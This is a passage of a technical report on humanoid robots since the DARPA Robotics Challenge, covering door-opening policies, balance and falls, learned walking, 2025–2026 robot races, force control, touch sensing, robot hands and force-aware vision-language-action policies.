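Without visual variety in its training, the policy failed at most doors because they looked different. Adding plain colours and changing light solved most of the problem. Varied lighting particularly helped with pull doors, raising the success rate by 25 percentage points. With all the textures and lighting changes, the policy still failed at about one door in six.

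### Comparing the policy with human operators

On real doors, DoorMan succeeded 83% of the time. Xue and colleagues also had people control the same robot with a virtual reality headset and joysticks. Experts, who had at least three months of full-time experience, succeeded 80% of the time, and novices, who had less than a day's, 60%. Each attempt began one metre in front of the door and ended one metre beyond it.

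The policy was also faster. The researchers report an advantage of 31.7% over novices and give two figures, 23.1% and 23.8%, for its advantage over experts. The abstract's "up to 31.7%" therefore refers to novices. The researchers also write that DoorMan's success rate was "28% better" than that of novices, but 83% is 23 percentage points, or 38%, higher than 60%. The 28% figure is how much lower the novices' rate was than DoorMan's.

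The number of real trials is missing, which matters more than these small inconsistencies. If the policy and the experts had 30 attempts each, the gap between 83% and 80% would be one successful attempt. The result supports the claim that DoorMan matched experts, but not that it was more reliable. Its lead over novices is much larger.

The human operators were also at a serious disadvantage because they could not feel how hard the handle and hinge were pushing back. So they often misjudged how far the robot should lean, and they had trouble following the door's arc. The test compares the policy with people using this equipment, and a person opening the door by hand would do far better.

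Calvert gives DoorMan's average time as 15.4 seconds per door, close to Nadia's best run. DoorMan started very near the door, so it is fairer to compare it with Alex's times without the approach, which were 17 seconds for the push door and 33 for the pull door. DoorMan ran its vision network on a separate computer, but Alex's computers were all on board, so a lost connection would not have stopped Alex. That would be important in the sort of disaster DARPA had in mind.

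### Authored behaviours and learned policies

Calvert estimates that his method is 50 to 100 times faster than DoorMan's at creating a behaviour or adapting one to a new type of door. He measured his own times but estimated DoorMan's from the steps in its published method. In his example, switching from a pull door to a sliding door might require changing only a few movements with his method, whereas DoorMan would need new simulated doors and another night of training.

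Xue and colleagues tested DoorMan, without retraining it, on real doors that were new to it but of a familiar type. Calvert's system needed nearly two hours of an expert's time for the break-room door, even though that was also an ordinary pull door with a lever. Calvert's method is better for a robot that will use the same few doors every day, because an engineer can find the movement that fails and fix it. DoorMan's learned policy is more promising for a robot that has to enter unfamiliar buildings, although its failures are harder to repair.

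The two methods can also be combined. Calvert has built an action that runs a learned movement as one step in an authored behaviour, and he suggests using it for the walk through the doorway. This seems sensible, since that is where his robots kept falling and where following a fixed list of footsteps leaves them least able to respond to a moving door.

### Any door and any stairs

In March 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* asked two roboticists whether their flagship robots could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. Both had worked on humanoids since the time of the DARPA contest. Jonathan Hurst is at Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, and Scott Kuindersma had recently left Boston Dynamics, which makes Atlas.

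Hurst said, "Not reliably," and Kuindersma said, "I don't think it's totally solved." Neither gave a success rate, so their answers are expert judgements, not measurements. But both know these robots well, and Hurst had a commercial reason to give a more favourable answer. Quanta's writer thought the robots could probably manage a particular door or staircase, and that the difficulty was handling all of them.

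The published results on doors are consistent with this. Calvert acknowledges that he did not show his system would work outside IHMC. DoorMan's tests covered three kinds of door, none of which slid or had a round knob. Neither project tested a humanoid on a broad sample of the doors in ordinary buildings.

A useful robot also has to get through many doors without help. If failures are independent, a robot with DoorMan's 83% success rate per door would get through five doors in a row only 39% of the time. To get through all five 95% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99% per door.

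## Walking, balance and navigation

IHMC's humanoids opened doors reliably but kept falling as they walked through. Yet walking has improved more since 2015 than any other physical skill tested in the DARPA contest. At the Finals, WPI-CMU's Atlas walked at 10 centimetres a second, taking one 40-centimetre step every four seconds. In April 2026, a humanoid ran a half-marathon in Beijing at an average of seven metres a second.

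### The capture point

Engineers often simplify a standing robot to a single weight on a light leg, rather like a broom balanced on a palm. The weight sits at the robot's centre of mass, which stays at a constant height z. If x is the horizontal position of the centre of mass and p is the point where the floor supports the robot, then

ẍ = (g/z)(x − p)

where ẍ is the horizontal acceleration and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A centre of mass that is ahead of the support point accelerates forwards, so the robot tips further and faster.

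To stop, a robot moving at speed v has to put its support point ahead of its centre of mass. The right place is the capture point:

x + v·√(z/g)

With the support point there, the equation gives an acceleration of −v·√(g/z), so the robot slows at a rate proportional to its speed and comes to rest directly above the support point. If the support point is nearer, the robot topples forwards over it. If it is further away, the robot stops before reaching it and falls back.

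For a centre of mass one metre high, √(z/g) is 0.32 seconds. If the robot is moving forwards at 0.3 metres a second, the capture point is about 10 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass. If the foot is 26 centimetres long and the centre of mass is above the middle of it, the toe is 13 centimetres ahead, so the robot can stop by shifting its weight towards its toes. If the robot is moving sideways at the same speed while standing on one foot 10 centimetres wide, the edge is only five centimetres away, so it has to take a step.

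The robot has to adjust its balance quickly, because the gap between the capture point and a fixed support point doubles every 0.22 seconds. At the Trials, DARPA added a half-second delay to the link between robot and operator. In that time, a two-centimetre error grows to almost ten centimetres, which is too fast for a remote operator to correct.

### Who fell at the Finals

Most humanoids at the Finals fell, according to Atkeson and colleagues. Crowe (2015), in *7 Things We Learned After the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, notes that most of the falls in a popular video of the first day happened while robots were trying to stand or walk. The video was a selection of the best falls, so this is only a rough guide. These are some of the falls that teams or reporters described:

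| Robot | Where it fell | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HKU's Atlas | Flat dirt, twice | Unclear, possibly a lost radio link |
| MIT's Atlas | Leaving the vehicle | The ankle kept moving as if on the pedal |
| MIT's Atlas | At the wall | A software error about the pelvis angle |
| IHMC's Atlas | Cinder blocks | An ankle reached its limit |
| IHMC's Atlas | Stairs | Haste, a software bug and a swaying body |
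| AIST-NEDO's humanoid | Coming off the rough ground | A four-centimetre error in the ground height |
| CHIMP | Doorway | It moved its tracks in an unstable position |

HKU's robot fell in the first minutes of the contest. Popular Science's *Twilight of the Bipeds* describes it and another two-legged robot shuffling around three concrete barriers and falling twice each before reaching the door.

Every fall with a known cause resulted from the robot's own actions. Atkeson and colleagues thought this was typical, and that researchers had spent too much effort on recovering from outside pushes. A four-centimetre error in the ground height is enough to cause trouble. If the ground is lower than the software calculated, the foot is still in the air when the robot starts to put weight on it. If the ground is higher, the foot hits it while still swinging forwards.

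IHMC's fall on the cinder blocks began when the robot stepped forwards and down from a high flat block to a tilted one, and the ankle of its back leg could bend no further. According to IHMC's final report to DARPA, this moved the support point to the front edge of the foot, where the controller could no longer adjust it. A support point ahead of the centre of mass accelerates the robot backwards, and the robot fell backwards. The team knew to lean the robot forwards and raise its body before such steps, but the operators had not realised that this step needed it.

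### Getting up again

None of the two-legged robots that fell got up without help. Atkeson and colleagues blame the design of the Atlas, which was top-heavy and had arms too weak to lift it reliably, especially if it was lying on stairs or in a door frame. People lifted fallen robots with a gantry.

Fear of damage also limited practice. Teams could not use safety lines at the rehearsal, so IHMC and WPI-CMU skipped most of the tasks. WPI-CMU's robot had never climbed a full set of stairs before the contest, because the team's safety line was too low and they did not trust the robot without one.

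CHIMP, which rolled on tracks, fell but got back up. It had landed on its side against a door frame, at an angle that its automatic recovery program could not handle. IEEE Spectrum reports that operators moved its limbs until it flopped onto its belly, and the program then stood it up.

Wheels and tracks give a robot a wider base than two legs do, but it must still balance. CHIMP and another robot, Aero, fell, and KAIST's and NimbRo's robots nearly fell. If a robot's centre of mass is one metre high, a ten-degree tilt moves it 18 centimetres towards the edge of the base. If the centre of mass is 25 centimetres behind the front edge, the same robot tips forward when it brakes at more than about 2.5 metres per second squared. CHIMP also slid back down the stairs twice before it reached the top.

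### Stopping before a fall

WPI-CMU's Atlas avoided falling partly because its software checked whether it was about to push itself over. The ordinary capture point cannot show this well, because a robot leaning hard on a wall may hardly be moving. The team therefore used a "corrected" capture point:

x + v·√(z/g) + Δ, where Δ = F·z/(m·g)

Here F is the horizontal force on the robot and m is its mass. The correction Δ is the same shift in the support point that a robot needs when pulling against a door closer. For a 180-kilogram Atlas with its centre of mass one metre up, a steady 100-newton force gives a correction of almost six centimetres, even if the robot is standing still.

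The robot had no skin to measure this force, so its software compared the actual motion of the centre of mass with the motion the simple model predicted, and attributed the difference to an outside force or an error in the modelled centre of mass. The corrected capture point had to stay within a safe region slightly smaller than the area covered by the feet. If it left that region during an arm movement, the software cancelled the movement and froze the robot's pose, while the balance controller kept running. An operator then worked out how to recover.

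This check stopped the robot when its forearm failed at the wall. Atkeson and colleagues credit the method with preventing two falls at the Finals. They also used data from the wall task to compare it with simpler warnings. A warning based on the centre of mass alone came too late because it ignored speed, and one based on the support point was noisy and caused false alarms.

IHMC used the ordinary capture point in a similar way. Its operators heard a beep when the point was about two centimetres off, and the software stopped the arms at four centimetres. Operators no longer had to check every movement three times for collisions. IHMC also found that when a fall was not fatal, the operators became less cautious, which made the robot walk faster and fall less often.

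Freezing works well for a robot with both feet on the ground, but a robot that freezes in the middle of a step may fall. WPI-CMU reduced this risk by walking so slowly that the robot could pause at any point. This put strict demands on the ankles, because the robot had to keep its capture point under one foot for most of each step. A faster walker can let the capture point leave that foot and put the other foot down in the right place. Atkeson and colleagues compare this to riding a bicycle, which is easier at a moderate speed than at a very slow one. The team's Atlas could walk at 0.4 metres a second, but for reliability the team had it walk at a quarter of that speed in the contest.

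### Motors that survive impacts

Two changes after the contest made fast walking practical. One was a new kind of electric motor, called quasi-direct-drive because it has little gearing between it and the joint. Quanta Magazine traces this motor to the Cheetah robots built by Sangbae Kim at MIT.

A conventional electric joint uses a small, fast motor, geared so that it might turn 100 times for each turn of the joint. Gears with a ratio of N multiply the motor's torque by N, but they multiply its resistance to a sudden movement of the joint by N². At a ratio of 100, that resistance is 10,000 times higher, so when the foot hits the ground, the leg cannot give way quickly and the gears take the shock. At a ratio of 10, as in a quasi-direct-drive joint, the resistance is only 100 times higher. Quasi-direct drive needs a larger motor, which makes the real advantage smaller than these figures suggest,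 though still large.

Low gearing also means less friction, so the electric current gives a good estimate of the force. The joint torque is approximately

τ = N·k·I

where I is the current and k is the motor's torque per ampere. If N is 10, k is 0.2 newton metres per ampere and the current is 15 amperes, the torque is 30 newton metres. At the end of a lower leg 0.3 metres long, that is a force of 100 newtons. The robot can detect that its foot has landed without a separate force sensor.

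The drawback is that motors with less gearing run hotter, because they need more current for the same torque and heating grows with the square of the current. Overheating is a known problem for the Unitree G1, the small humanoid in the DoorMan experiments. An industry analyst interviewed in July 2026 said that operators got 5 to 15 minutes of work from a G1 before it had to stop for 10 minutes, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). Unitree builds its robots cheaply, so other makers' motors may overheat less.

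### Learning to walk in simulation

The other change was reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that also produced DoorMan. Kim told Quanta that people had tried it on robots before, but with conventional motors "the robot just breaks" when the policy makes a mistake. He thinks learning solved much of the walking problem and the hardware made that possible.

Laboratories differ in the details, but a typical training loop for walking works like this:

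1. **Create the robots.** A simulator starts several thousand copies of the robot. Each has slightly different physics, such as a heavier body, weaker motors, a slippery floor or a delay in its sensors.
2. **Choose actions.** About 50 times a second, the policy receives each copy's joint angles, body tilt and turning speed, along with a command such as "walk forwards at one metre a second". It outputs a target angle for every joint.
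3. **Simulate the result.** The simulator calculates the forces on the feet and the resulting movement.
4. **Score it.** Each copy earns a reward for following the command and loses some for wasted effort or jerky movement. A fall ends its attempt.
5. **Update the policy.** After a short period, the training software finds the actions that led to more reward than expected and adjusts the neural network to make them more likely.
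6. **Start again.** Fallen copies restart, and successful ones may get rougher ground or random shoves. The loop repeats thousands of times.

If 4,096 simulated robots each walk for an hour, the network gets about 171 days of practice, and none of the falls damages anything. Engineers then copy the trained network onto the real robot.

A simple reward for step 4 is

r = exp(−(v* − v)²/0.25) − c·Στ²

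where v* is the commanded speed, v is the actual speed, τ is the torque at each joint and c is a small number that sets the price of effort. At exactly the right speed, the first term is 1. If the robot should walk at one metre a second but manages only half that, the term falls to 0.37.

Training maximises the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting a little less. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before, a reward one second away still has about 60% of its value. A policy therefore learns to avoid movements that would cause a fall half a second later. The quadratic program of 2015 could not avoid such movements by itself.

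Varying the physics in step 1 helps with modelling errors that the DARPA teams could not eliminate through programming. Atkeson and colleagues list errors they had encountered in models of even simple robots, including those caused by friction that changed with dust and leaking oil, play in the bearings and bending parts. A policy trained with only one value for friction may depend on that value. Training it to walk under thousands of combinations of physical conditions makes it more likely that the real robot will resemble one of them.

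Reward can also produce movements that no engineer planned. In August 2026, a humanoid called Tien Kung Omni won a 400-metre race in Beijing in 45.66 seconds, holding its hands in front of its face. Its developers had started with a human arm swing, as they explained in Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026). During training in simulation, the robot settled into this posture, which puts less load on the shoulder motors. A normal swing could have overheated them before the finish.

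As with doors, a learned policy is harder to repair than a program, and engineers may not know exactly why it works. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics told Quanta that Gill Pratt, who ran the DARPA contest, had worried that robots would learn to walk before people understood how walking works. Pratt remembers the conversation differently and denies that this worried him.

### Races in 2025 and 2026

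Races in Beijing provide the clearest measurements of recent progress. Only six of 21 robots finished the first half-marathon for humanoids in April 2025, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record*. The winner took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that operators had to guide most of the robots throughout.

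A year later, Lightning, a robot from the phone maker Honor, won in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human record of about 57 minutes. Lightning navigated by itself, as did about 40% of the robots, while people controlled the others remotely, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). A remotely controlled Honor robot finished first, in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but Lightning won because the scoring favoured autonomy. The gap between them was only about two minutes, so navigating by itself slowed Lightning little, if at all.

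The course had more than ten types of terrain, according to the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026), but the robots had their own lane. One fell at the start and another hit a barrier.

In August 2026, Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games, also in Beijing, beating Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026) puts the best time at the previous year's Games at over 12 seconds, and Understanding AI puts it at over 20. The improvement was large in either case, but the reports do not make clear how much the robots steered themselves.

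The robots were less impressive at stopping, and a video in Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026) shows them collapsing one after another beyond the finish line, with some leaving on stretchers. To stop in a single step at the winner's average speed, a robot with its centre of mass one metre up would have to step on its capture point, 3.7 metres ahead. No leg can reach that far, so a sprinter needs many well-placed steps to slow down.

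A fall is now less likely to end a robot's run. Guo Yijie, who leads the development of Tiangong Ultra and Tien Kung Omni, said that falling is normal in competition and that his team trains the robots to get up quickly. *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives no success rate for these recoveries, but in 2015 no two-legged robot got back up after a fall.

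### Why manipulation improved more slowly

Walking involves few kinds of contact. On open ground, only the feet touch anything, and each foot is either down or raised. The ground also stays still. Brian Machado, head of the robot maker Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". By contrast, a hand may touch an object with several fingers and the palm, and the object can slip, turn or bend in response.

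Walking is also easier to simulate than handling objects, because a fairly stiff foot on hard ground needs only a few numbers, such as friction and stiffness, and training can vary them all. Understanding AI gives a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water as examples of objects that behave very differently when someone picks them up. A simulator would need a good model of each. This fits Ken Goldberg's observation that simulation works for running but not for useful work with the hands.

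Success is also easier to measure in walking than in a task such as making a sandwich. A simulator can calculate at every instant whether a robot is upright and moving at the right speed, so a policy gets useful feedback even from a clumsy first step. Most early attempts at making a sandwich achieve nothing, and someone has to define what counts as partial success.

Navigation has the further advantage that the robot usually has room for error. It builds a map with cameras or a laser scanner, estimates its own position on the map, plans a path around obstacles and sends the walking policy a speed and direction. Then it measures its position again and corrects the path. A robot 60 centimetres wide in a corridor 1.5 metres wide has 45 centimetres on each side, so being 10 centimetres off course is harmless. A gripper that opens to nine centimetres has only one centimetre on each side of a seven-centimetre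 glass. If it is 10 centimetres off, it misses the glass or knocks it over.

Nobody has measured how much each of these differences matters, but the new Atlas offers a comparison. Quanta describes it as gliding like a gymnast when it touches only the floor but moving very slowly when it grasps car parts. Its body is the same in both cases, so weak or slow motors cannot explain why it slows down.

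### Stairs and cluttered ground

Much of this advantage disappears when the robot has to put its feet in exact places. If a stair is 28 centimetres deep and the robot's foot is 26 centimetres long, the whole foot fits only if it lands within a two-centimetre range. An Atlas could also hit the next stair with its calf, so at the 2015 Finals WPI-CMU turned the robot's feet outwards and other Atlas teams had their robots climb on their toes. Fast running on a road is weak evidence that a robot can climb any staircase, and the developers of Atlas and Digit did not claim in 2026 that theirs could.

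The Beijing Games give a rough idea of how much obstacles slow robots down. The team that won the 400 metres in 45.66 seconds also won the 400-metre obstacle race the next day, but in 4 minutes 11.44 seconds, five and a half times as long. Guo said the hardest part was controlling the whole body in response to what the robot perceived around it.

Rubble is harder still, because it may move under the robot's weight. After the DARPA contest, IHMC had its Atlas shift its weight around on each new foothold to find out which parts of the foot had support. The robot could then balance on the edge of a tilted cinder block without knowing the block's exact shape beforehand, but this was in a laboratory, on blocks that stayed in place. Atkeson and colleagues point out that on gravel or loose debris, a robot often has to make a foothold by pressing the material down with its foot, and its planner has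 to predict where the ground will then hold.

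## Force, touch and hands

Walking on gravel and picking up a glass both require a robot to control how hard it presses as well as where it moves. Most robots directly control only their position. The software gives each joint a target angle, and the motor pushes as hard as needed to reach it, up to its limit. This suits a factory arm that welds car doors, because the doors are always in the same place, but it is much less suited to a kitchen, where objects move around.

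### Stiff and soft control

Engineers have had an alternative for more than 40 years, according to Quanta Magazine. Impedance control makes a robot's hand behave as though a spring and a shock absorber joined it to its target. If the target moves slowly, the force in any one direction is

F = K(x_desired − x) − D·v

where F is the force the controller applies through the hand, x_desired is the target position, x is the hand's actual position and v is its velocity. The stiffness K, in newtons per metre, is the strength of the imaginary spring. The damping D is the strength of the shock absorber, which keeps the hand from bouncing.

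Suppose a robot misjudges the position of a wine glass, and its hand comes to rest against the glass 5 millimetres short of the target. The hand is no longer moving, so only the spring exerts force. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the hand pushes on the glass with 10,000 × 0.005 = 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag, while with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre it pushes with 2.5 newtons.

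A robot under position control behaves as if K were very high, so it has to move slowly near delicate things. If it needs 50 milliseconds to detect contact and stop, a target position moving at 10 centimetres a second travels another 5 millimetres, and the stiff hand reaches 50 newtons. At one centimetre a second, it reaches only 5 newtons. The soft hand can approach at the higher speed and still push with 2.5 newtons, plus whatever the moving arm adds on impact. Moving slowly only helps if the robot detects the contact, because a stiff robot that doesn't will end up pressing just as hard, however slowly it approaches.

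Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, compared this to moving a chair with a car, which is possible if the driver goes slowly enough. According to Quanta, this is partly why the new Atlas slows down so much when it grasps car parts.

But a soft hand is less accurate. A 10-newton load pulls the soft hand two centimetres away from its target, compared with one millimetre for the stiff hand. Engineers therefore often set a different stiffness for each direction. In Scott Kuindersma's example, a robot writing on a whiteboard uses a soft spring towards the board, so that it doesn't crush the pen, and a stiff one along the board, so that the letters come out right. Someone has to know the task in advance to choose those settings, so the method works well in factories but has been hard to extend to other settings.

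### What a camera misses

*Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction* explains that an object slips when the load on it exceeds the grip force multiplied by the coefficient of friction. A 300-gram glass weighs about three newtons. If the coefficient is 0.5, the fingers need a combined grip of six newtons, or three from each side. If water lowers the coefficient to 0.25, they need 12. A robot that grips with a combined eight newtons will hold the dry glass and drop the wet one, and the camera images may look almost the same until the wet glass moves.

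People can tighten their grip before a held object moves in their fingers. In *Grip force control under sudden change of friction*, people held an object still while its surface became more slippery, and they gripped harder even though it had not moved. Small parts of the skin had begun to slip, and the nerves detected it. In *High-resolution imaging of skin deformation*, Delhaye, Jarocka and colleagues (2021) recorded from single nerve fibres as a transparent surface slid across a fingertip, and every fibre responded to the slip.

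When a robot plugs something in, its own gripper and the plug block the view. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) measured the force at a robot's wrist as it inserted a two-pin plug. The force was zero during the approach, rose as the pins searched for the holes, dropped to almost nothing as they went in, and rose sharply when the plug was fully seated. By then the wrist camera could not see the holes, and the picture barely changed. Similarly, the resistance of a door latch drops before the door visibly moves.

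Cameras give some information about force, because soft objects deform under pressure. *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (2026) describes a policy that proposes 32 possible actions, estimates from images how much force each would involve, and picks the one whose estimated force is closest to a target. This improved success on all four tasks, which included lifting a soda can and picking a berry. On the hardest task, pivoting a plate against a table, the policy still succeeded only 46.7% of the time.

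### The human hand in numbers

About 17,000 nerve fibres for touch serve the palm side of each human hand, according to Corniani and Saal (2020), in *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body*. They come in four types:

| Fibre type | Number per hand | Per cm² at the fingertip | Per cm² in the palm | Mainly detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-adapting I | 7,310 | 141 | 25 | Slight slipping |
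| Slowly adapting I | 4,250 | 70 | 10 | Gentle, lasting pressure |
| Slowly adapting II | 3,230 | 12 | 12 | Skin stretch |
| Fast-adapting II | 2,200 | 25 | 10 | Vibration |

Fast-adapting fibres respond only while the skin is moving, and slowly adapting ones also respond to steady pressure. A single fast-adapting I fibre branches to about 40 tiny sense organs. The hand has more than 155,000 sense organs of that kind alone, so the often-quoted figure of 17,000 touch sensors in a hand is too low.

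In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, a veteran roboticist whose companies' products include the Roomba vacuum cleaner, uses two videos to show the effect of losing feeling in the fingertips. In the first, from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, as is the second, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long. The videos show only one person doing one task, and she could still feel forces through her muscles. She lit the match even with numb fingertips, so fingertip touch made her much faster and surer but was not strictly necessary.

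### What robot hands can do

The best robot hands now have nearly as many joints as a human hand. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, finds that leading designs are converging on 20 to 22 independently driven joints. Prices have spread out enormously:

| Hand | Independently driven joints | Life | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Dexterous Hand | 20 | Not stated | Over $100,000 |
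| Wuji Hand | 20 | Over 300,000 grasps (maker's claim) | About $16,000 |
| Unitree Dex5-S | 22 | Not stated | About $6,500 |
| ORCA | 17 | 10,000 cycles (tested) | Under 2,000 Swiss francs in materials |
| Linkerbot O6 | 6 | Not stated | About $930 |
| Aero Hand Open | 7 motors for 16 joints | 400,000 cycles (tested) | $314 in parts |

These figures may be unreliable. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) compared 33 hands and found that for most of them, nobody outside the maker had measured the specifications. The term "fingertip force" referred to six different measurements. Material costs can also be misleading, since *Ruka-v2* (2026) puts ORCA at about $3,500.

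Pei thinks durability is now the main limit on robot hands. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so a hand that lasts 300,000 to 500,000 grasps would wear out in one to two months. Pei warns that this is not a replacement schedule, because makers test with different loads and define failure differently. The load matters a lot. Companies that install robots report that some popular hands fail after about 50 grasps of a five-kilogram object. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) tested a hand for more than 90 hours, but the hand only opened and closed.

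Touch sensors are cheap and can detect very fine detail, but they wear out. Abuelsamen reports that one camera-based fingertip sensor costs about $15 to make in batches of a thousand. Xiaomi's latest hand has 1,500 sensing points, less than a tenth of the number of nerve fibres in a human hand. A research fingertip called Digit 360 has millions of sensing points but is not for sale. According to Newman, no company has made very dense fingertip sensors that withstand heavy use.

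*ORCA* (Christoph, Eberlein and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ORCA hand ran for about 20 hours without a hardware failure. But Abuelsamen notes that in the hand's durability tests, the silicone skin on two fingertips began to degrade after 2,000 to 4,000 grasps, and sensor wires snapped on three after 4,500 to 7,000. A fresh fingertip could detect a touch of 0.05 newtons, but a degraded one needed 6.38 newtons, so the robot could hold a dry glass without detecting the contact.

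Few researchers use touch. Of the 113 learning methods for many-fingered hands that Abuelsamen reviewed, only eight had a policy that read touch sensors on a real hand. Most of those reduced each sensor's reading to "touching" or "not touching". That can be enough for some skills. For example, one policy had a robot hand turn objects in its fingers using 16 such sensors and no camera.

### Why policies output positions

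Learned policies for manipulation mostly output positions because positions are what the training data contain. A video shows where a hand went, but not whether it gripped with a force of two newtons or 20. Kuindersma told Quanta that many of the signals needed for intelligent force control are missing from videos and human demonstrations. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, acknowledged that her field's models basically learn to move between poses.

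Demonstrations by remote control are a little better, depending on what the robot records. By the impedance equation, if an operator steers the hand's target 5 millimetres into a board and the stiffness is 500 newtons per metre, the robot presses with 2.5 newtons. A recording of the target contains this force indirectly, and a policy that copies it will press about equally hard on a board in the same place. If the robot records only where the hand actually went, the force is lost. The operator also usually cannot feel the board, so the force may have been a poor one to copy.

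Speed is another reason policies output position commands. Large neural networks are too slow for the inner loop that sets motor torques, so it is convenient to have them send position commands to a faster controller. The policy for the robot arm used by Parés-Morlans and colleagues sent a new command 15 times a second. Each command was a small displacement of the hand, which an impedance controller turned into motor torques 1,000 times a second.

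### Adding force to a policy

Parés-Morlans and colleagues at Stanford ran almost 2,500 real trials to find out why such policies fail when the robot touches things. They started from π0.5, Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. They gave every version the same 100 demonstrations of each task and tested it 40 times per task.

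They suspected that part of the problem lay in how π0.5 was trained, rather than in sensing. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random numbers and gradually removing the noise. It would learn corrections of less than a millimetre from examples that are almost free of noise, but its usual training rarely uses them. The researchers made those examples about six times as common. Separately, they added readings from a wrist force sensor, including those from the previous two seconds.

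| Task | π0.5 | Changed training | Changed training and force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a plug | 30% | 50% | 57.5% |
| Insert a USB connector | 37.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Push a button until it locks | 12.5% | 57.5% | 75% |
| Erase a whiteboard | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Insert a key | 15% | 37.5% | 60% |
| Average | 39% | 56% | 66% |

The changed training accounts for 17 of the 27 percentage points gained, and force sensing for the other 10. Comparing a plain policy with an improved one that also has a force sensor can therefore easily overstate the sensor's contribution.

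Force helped most in the button and key tasks. The researchers chose identical-looking keys of different lengths so that the camera could not show how far to push. This is a fair test of whether the policy uses force, but it doesn't show in how many household tasks vision is similarly limited. Erasing the whiteboard needed no force sensor because the soft controller kept the eraser pressed against the board.

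They also trained a version in which random noise replaced the force readings. It succeeded with the key only 5% of the time, compared with 60% for the version with real readings. That gap exaggerates the value of force readings, because the policy with no force input succeeded 37.5% of the time, so the noise itself must have done some harm.

A force sensor does not always help. Two earlier methods, ForceVLA and TA-VLA, averaged 40.5% and 37.5% in the Stanford tests, about the same as π0.5 without force data. But in the tests in *FAWAM* (2026), which included peeling a cucumber and wiping a vase, both methods scored 63.75%, compared with 47.5% for π0.5. That paper's own force-based policy scored 73.75%, and 85% after further training in which people corrected its mistakes.

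In *A2I-VLA* (2026), a policy that combined force and touch sensing succeeded 95% of the time across three tasks, compared with 70% for π0.5. On one of the tasks, putting a ring on a shaft, it succeeded in all 20 trials and π0.5 in 17. Sensing force can also make a robot gentler. In *FAVLA* (2026), the peak force during a gear assembly fell from more than 12 newtons to 7.6.

All these tests favour force to some degree, because the researchers were promoting a force-based method and chose tasks with a lot of contact. On ordinary bowl stacking, the Stanford policy with force succeeded 75% of the time, barely more than π0.5 at 70%. Still, the gains on contact tasks are too consistent to dismiss. Most are between 10 and 25 percentage points, though many failures remained even with force.

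### Will vision be enough?

Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models learned from signals that people already knew how to record, send and replay. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has done the same for touch. He says Figure and Tesla expect video of human hands to be enough, and he predicts that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

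One of Brooks's sources has since retracted part of the case. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at the robot company Robust.AI, published a list of 15 chores in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, including some he thought were beyond current methods. He expected spreading peanut butter to require force feedback and using a key to require a hand with many fingers. Physical Intelligence did both with cameras and two-fingered grippers. "I was wrong on all those counts," Holson wrote, as quoted in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 chores within months.

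This is strong evidence that such chores can be done without touch, but much weaker evidence of dexterity. The company reported that its robots succeeded 52% of the time on average, after training on practice data for each chore. Their grippers were too wide to turn a shirt sleeve the right way out, and they could peel an orange only with a tool.

Parada said her team had been surprised "at how far you can push it" without any other sensing, but she thought that even an internet-sized collection of position data would probably not be enough. Kuindersma was firmer. He said it would be an overstatement to claim that every useful task needs force control, but that for useful, autonomous humanoids, "Force as a first-class citizen is absolutely required." Both, though, expect position-only policies to reach a limit eventually. Frank Park, who co-wrote a standard robotics textbook, wants to go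 further and replace the VLA design with one that can learn force and acceleration from the start.

### What teleoperation proves

Russ Tedrake of MIT blames the lag on control. He told Quanta that today's hardware is exceptional, and that it is "incredibly capable" when a person controls it remotely.

If a person can open a jar by remotely controlling a robot, then the robot's motors, joints and cameras are good enough for that jar, and better control would let the robot do it alone. But this doesn't show that a policy could learn the skill from camera images, because the operator draws on a lifetime of touching things. Brooks cites Johansson's finding that people look at an object, judge what it is made of and predict how much force it will need. A policy trained only on video has no measurements of those forces in its training data. Opening one jar also doesn't show that the robot's hand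 would survive a month of opening jars.

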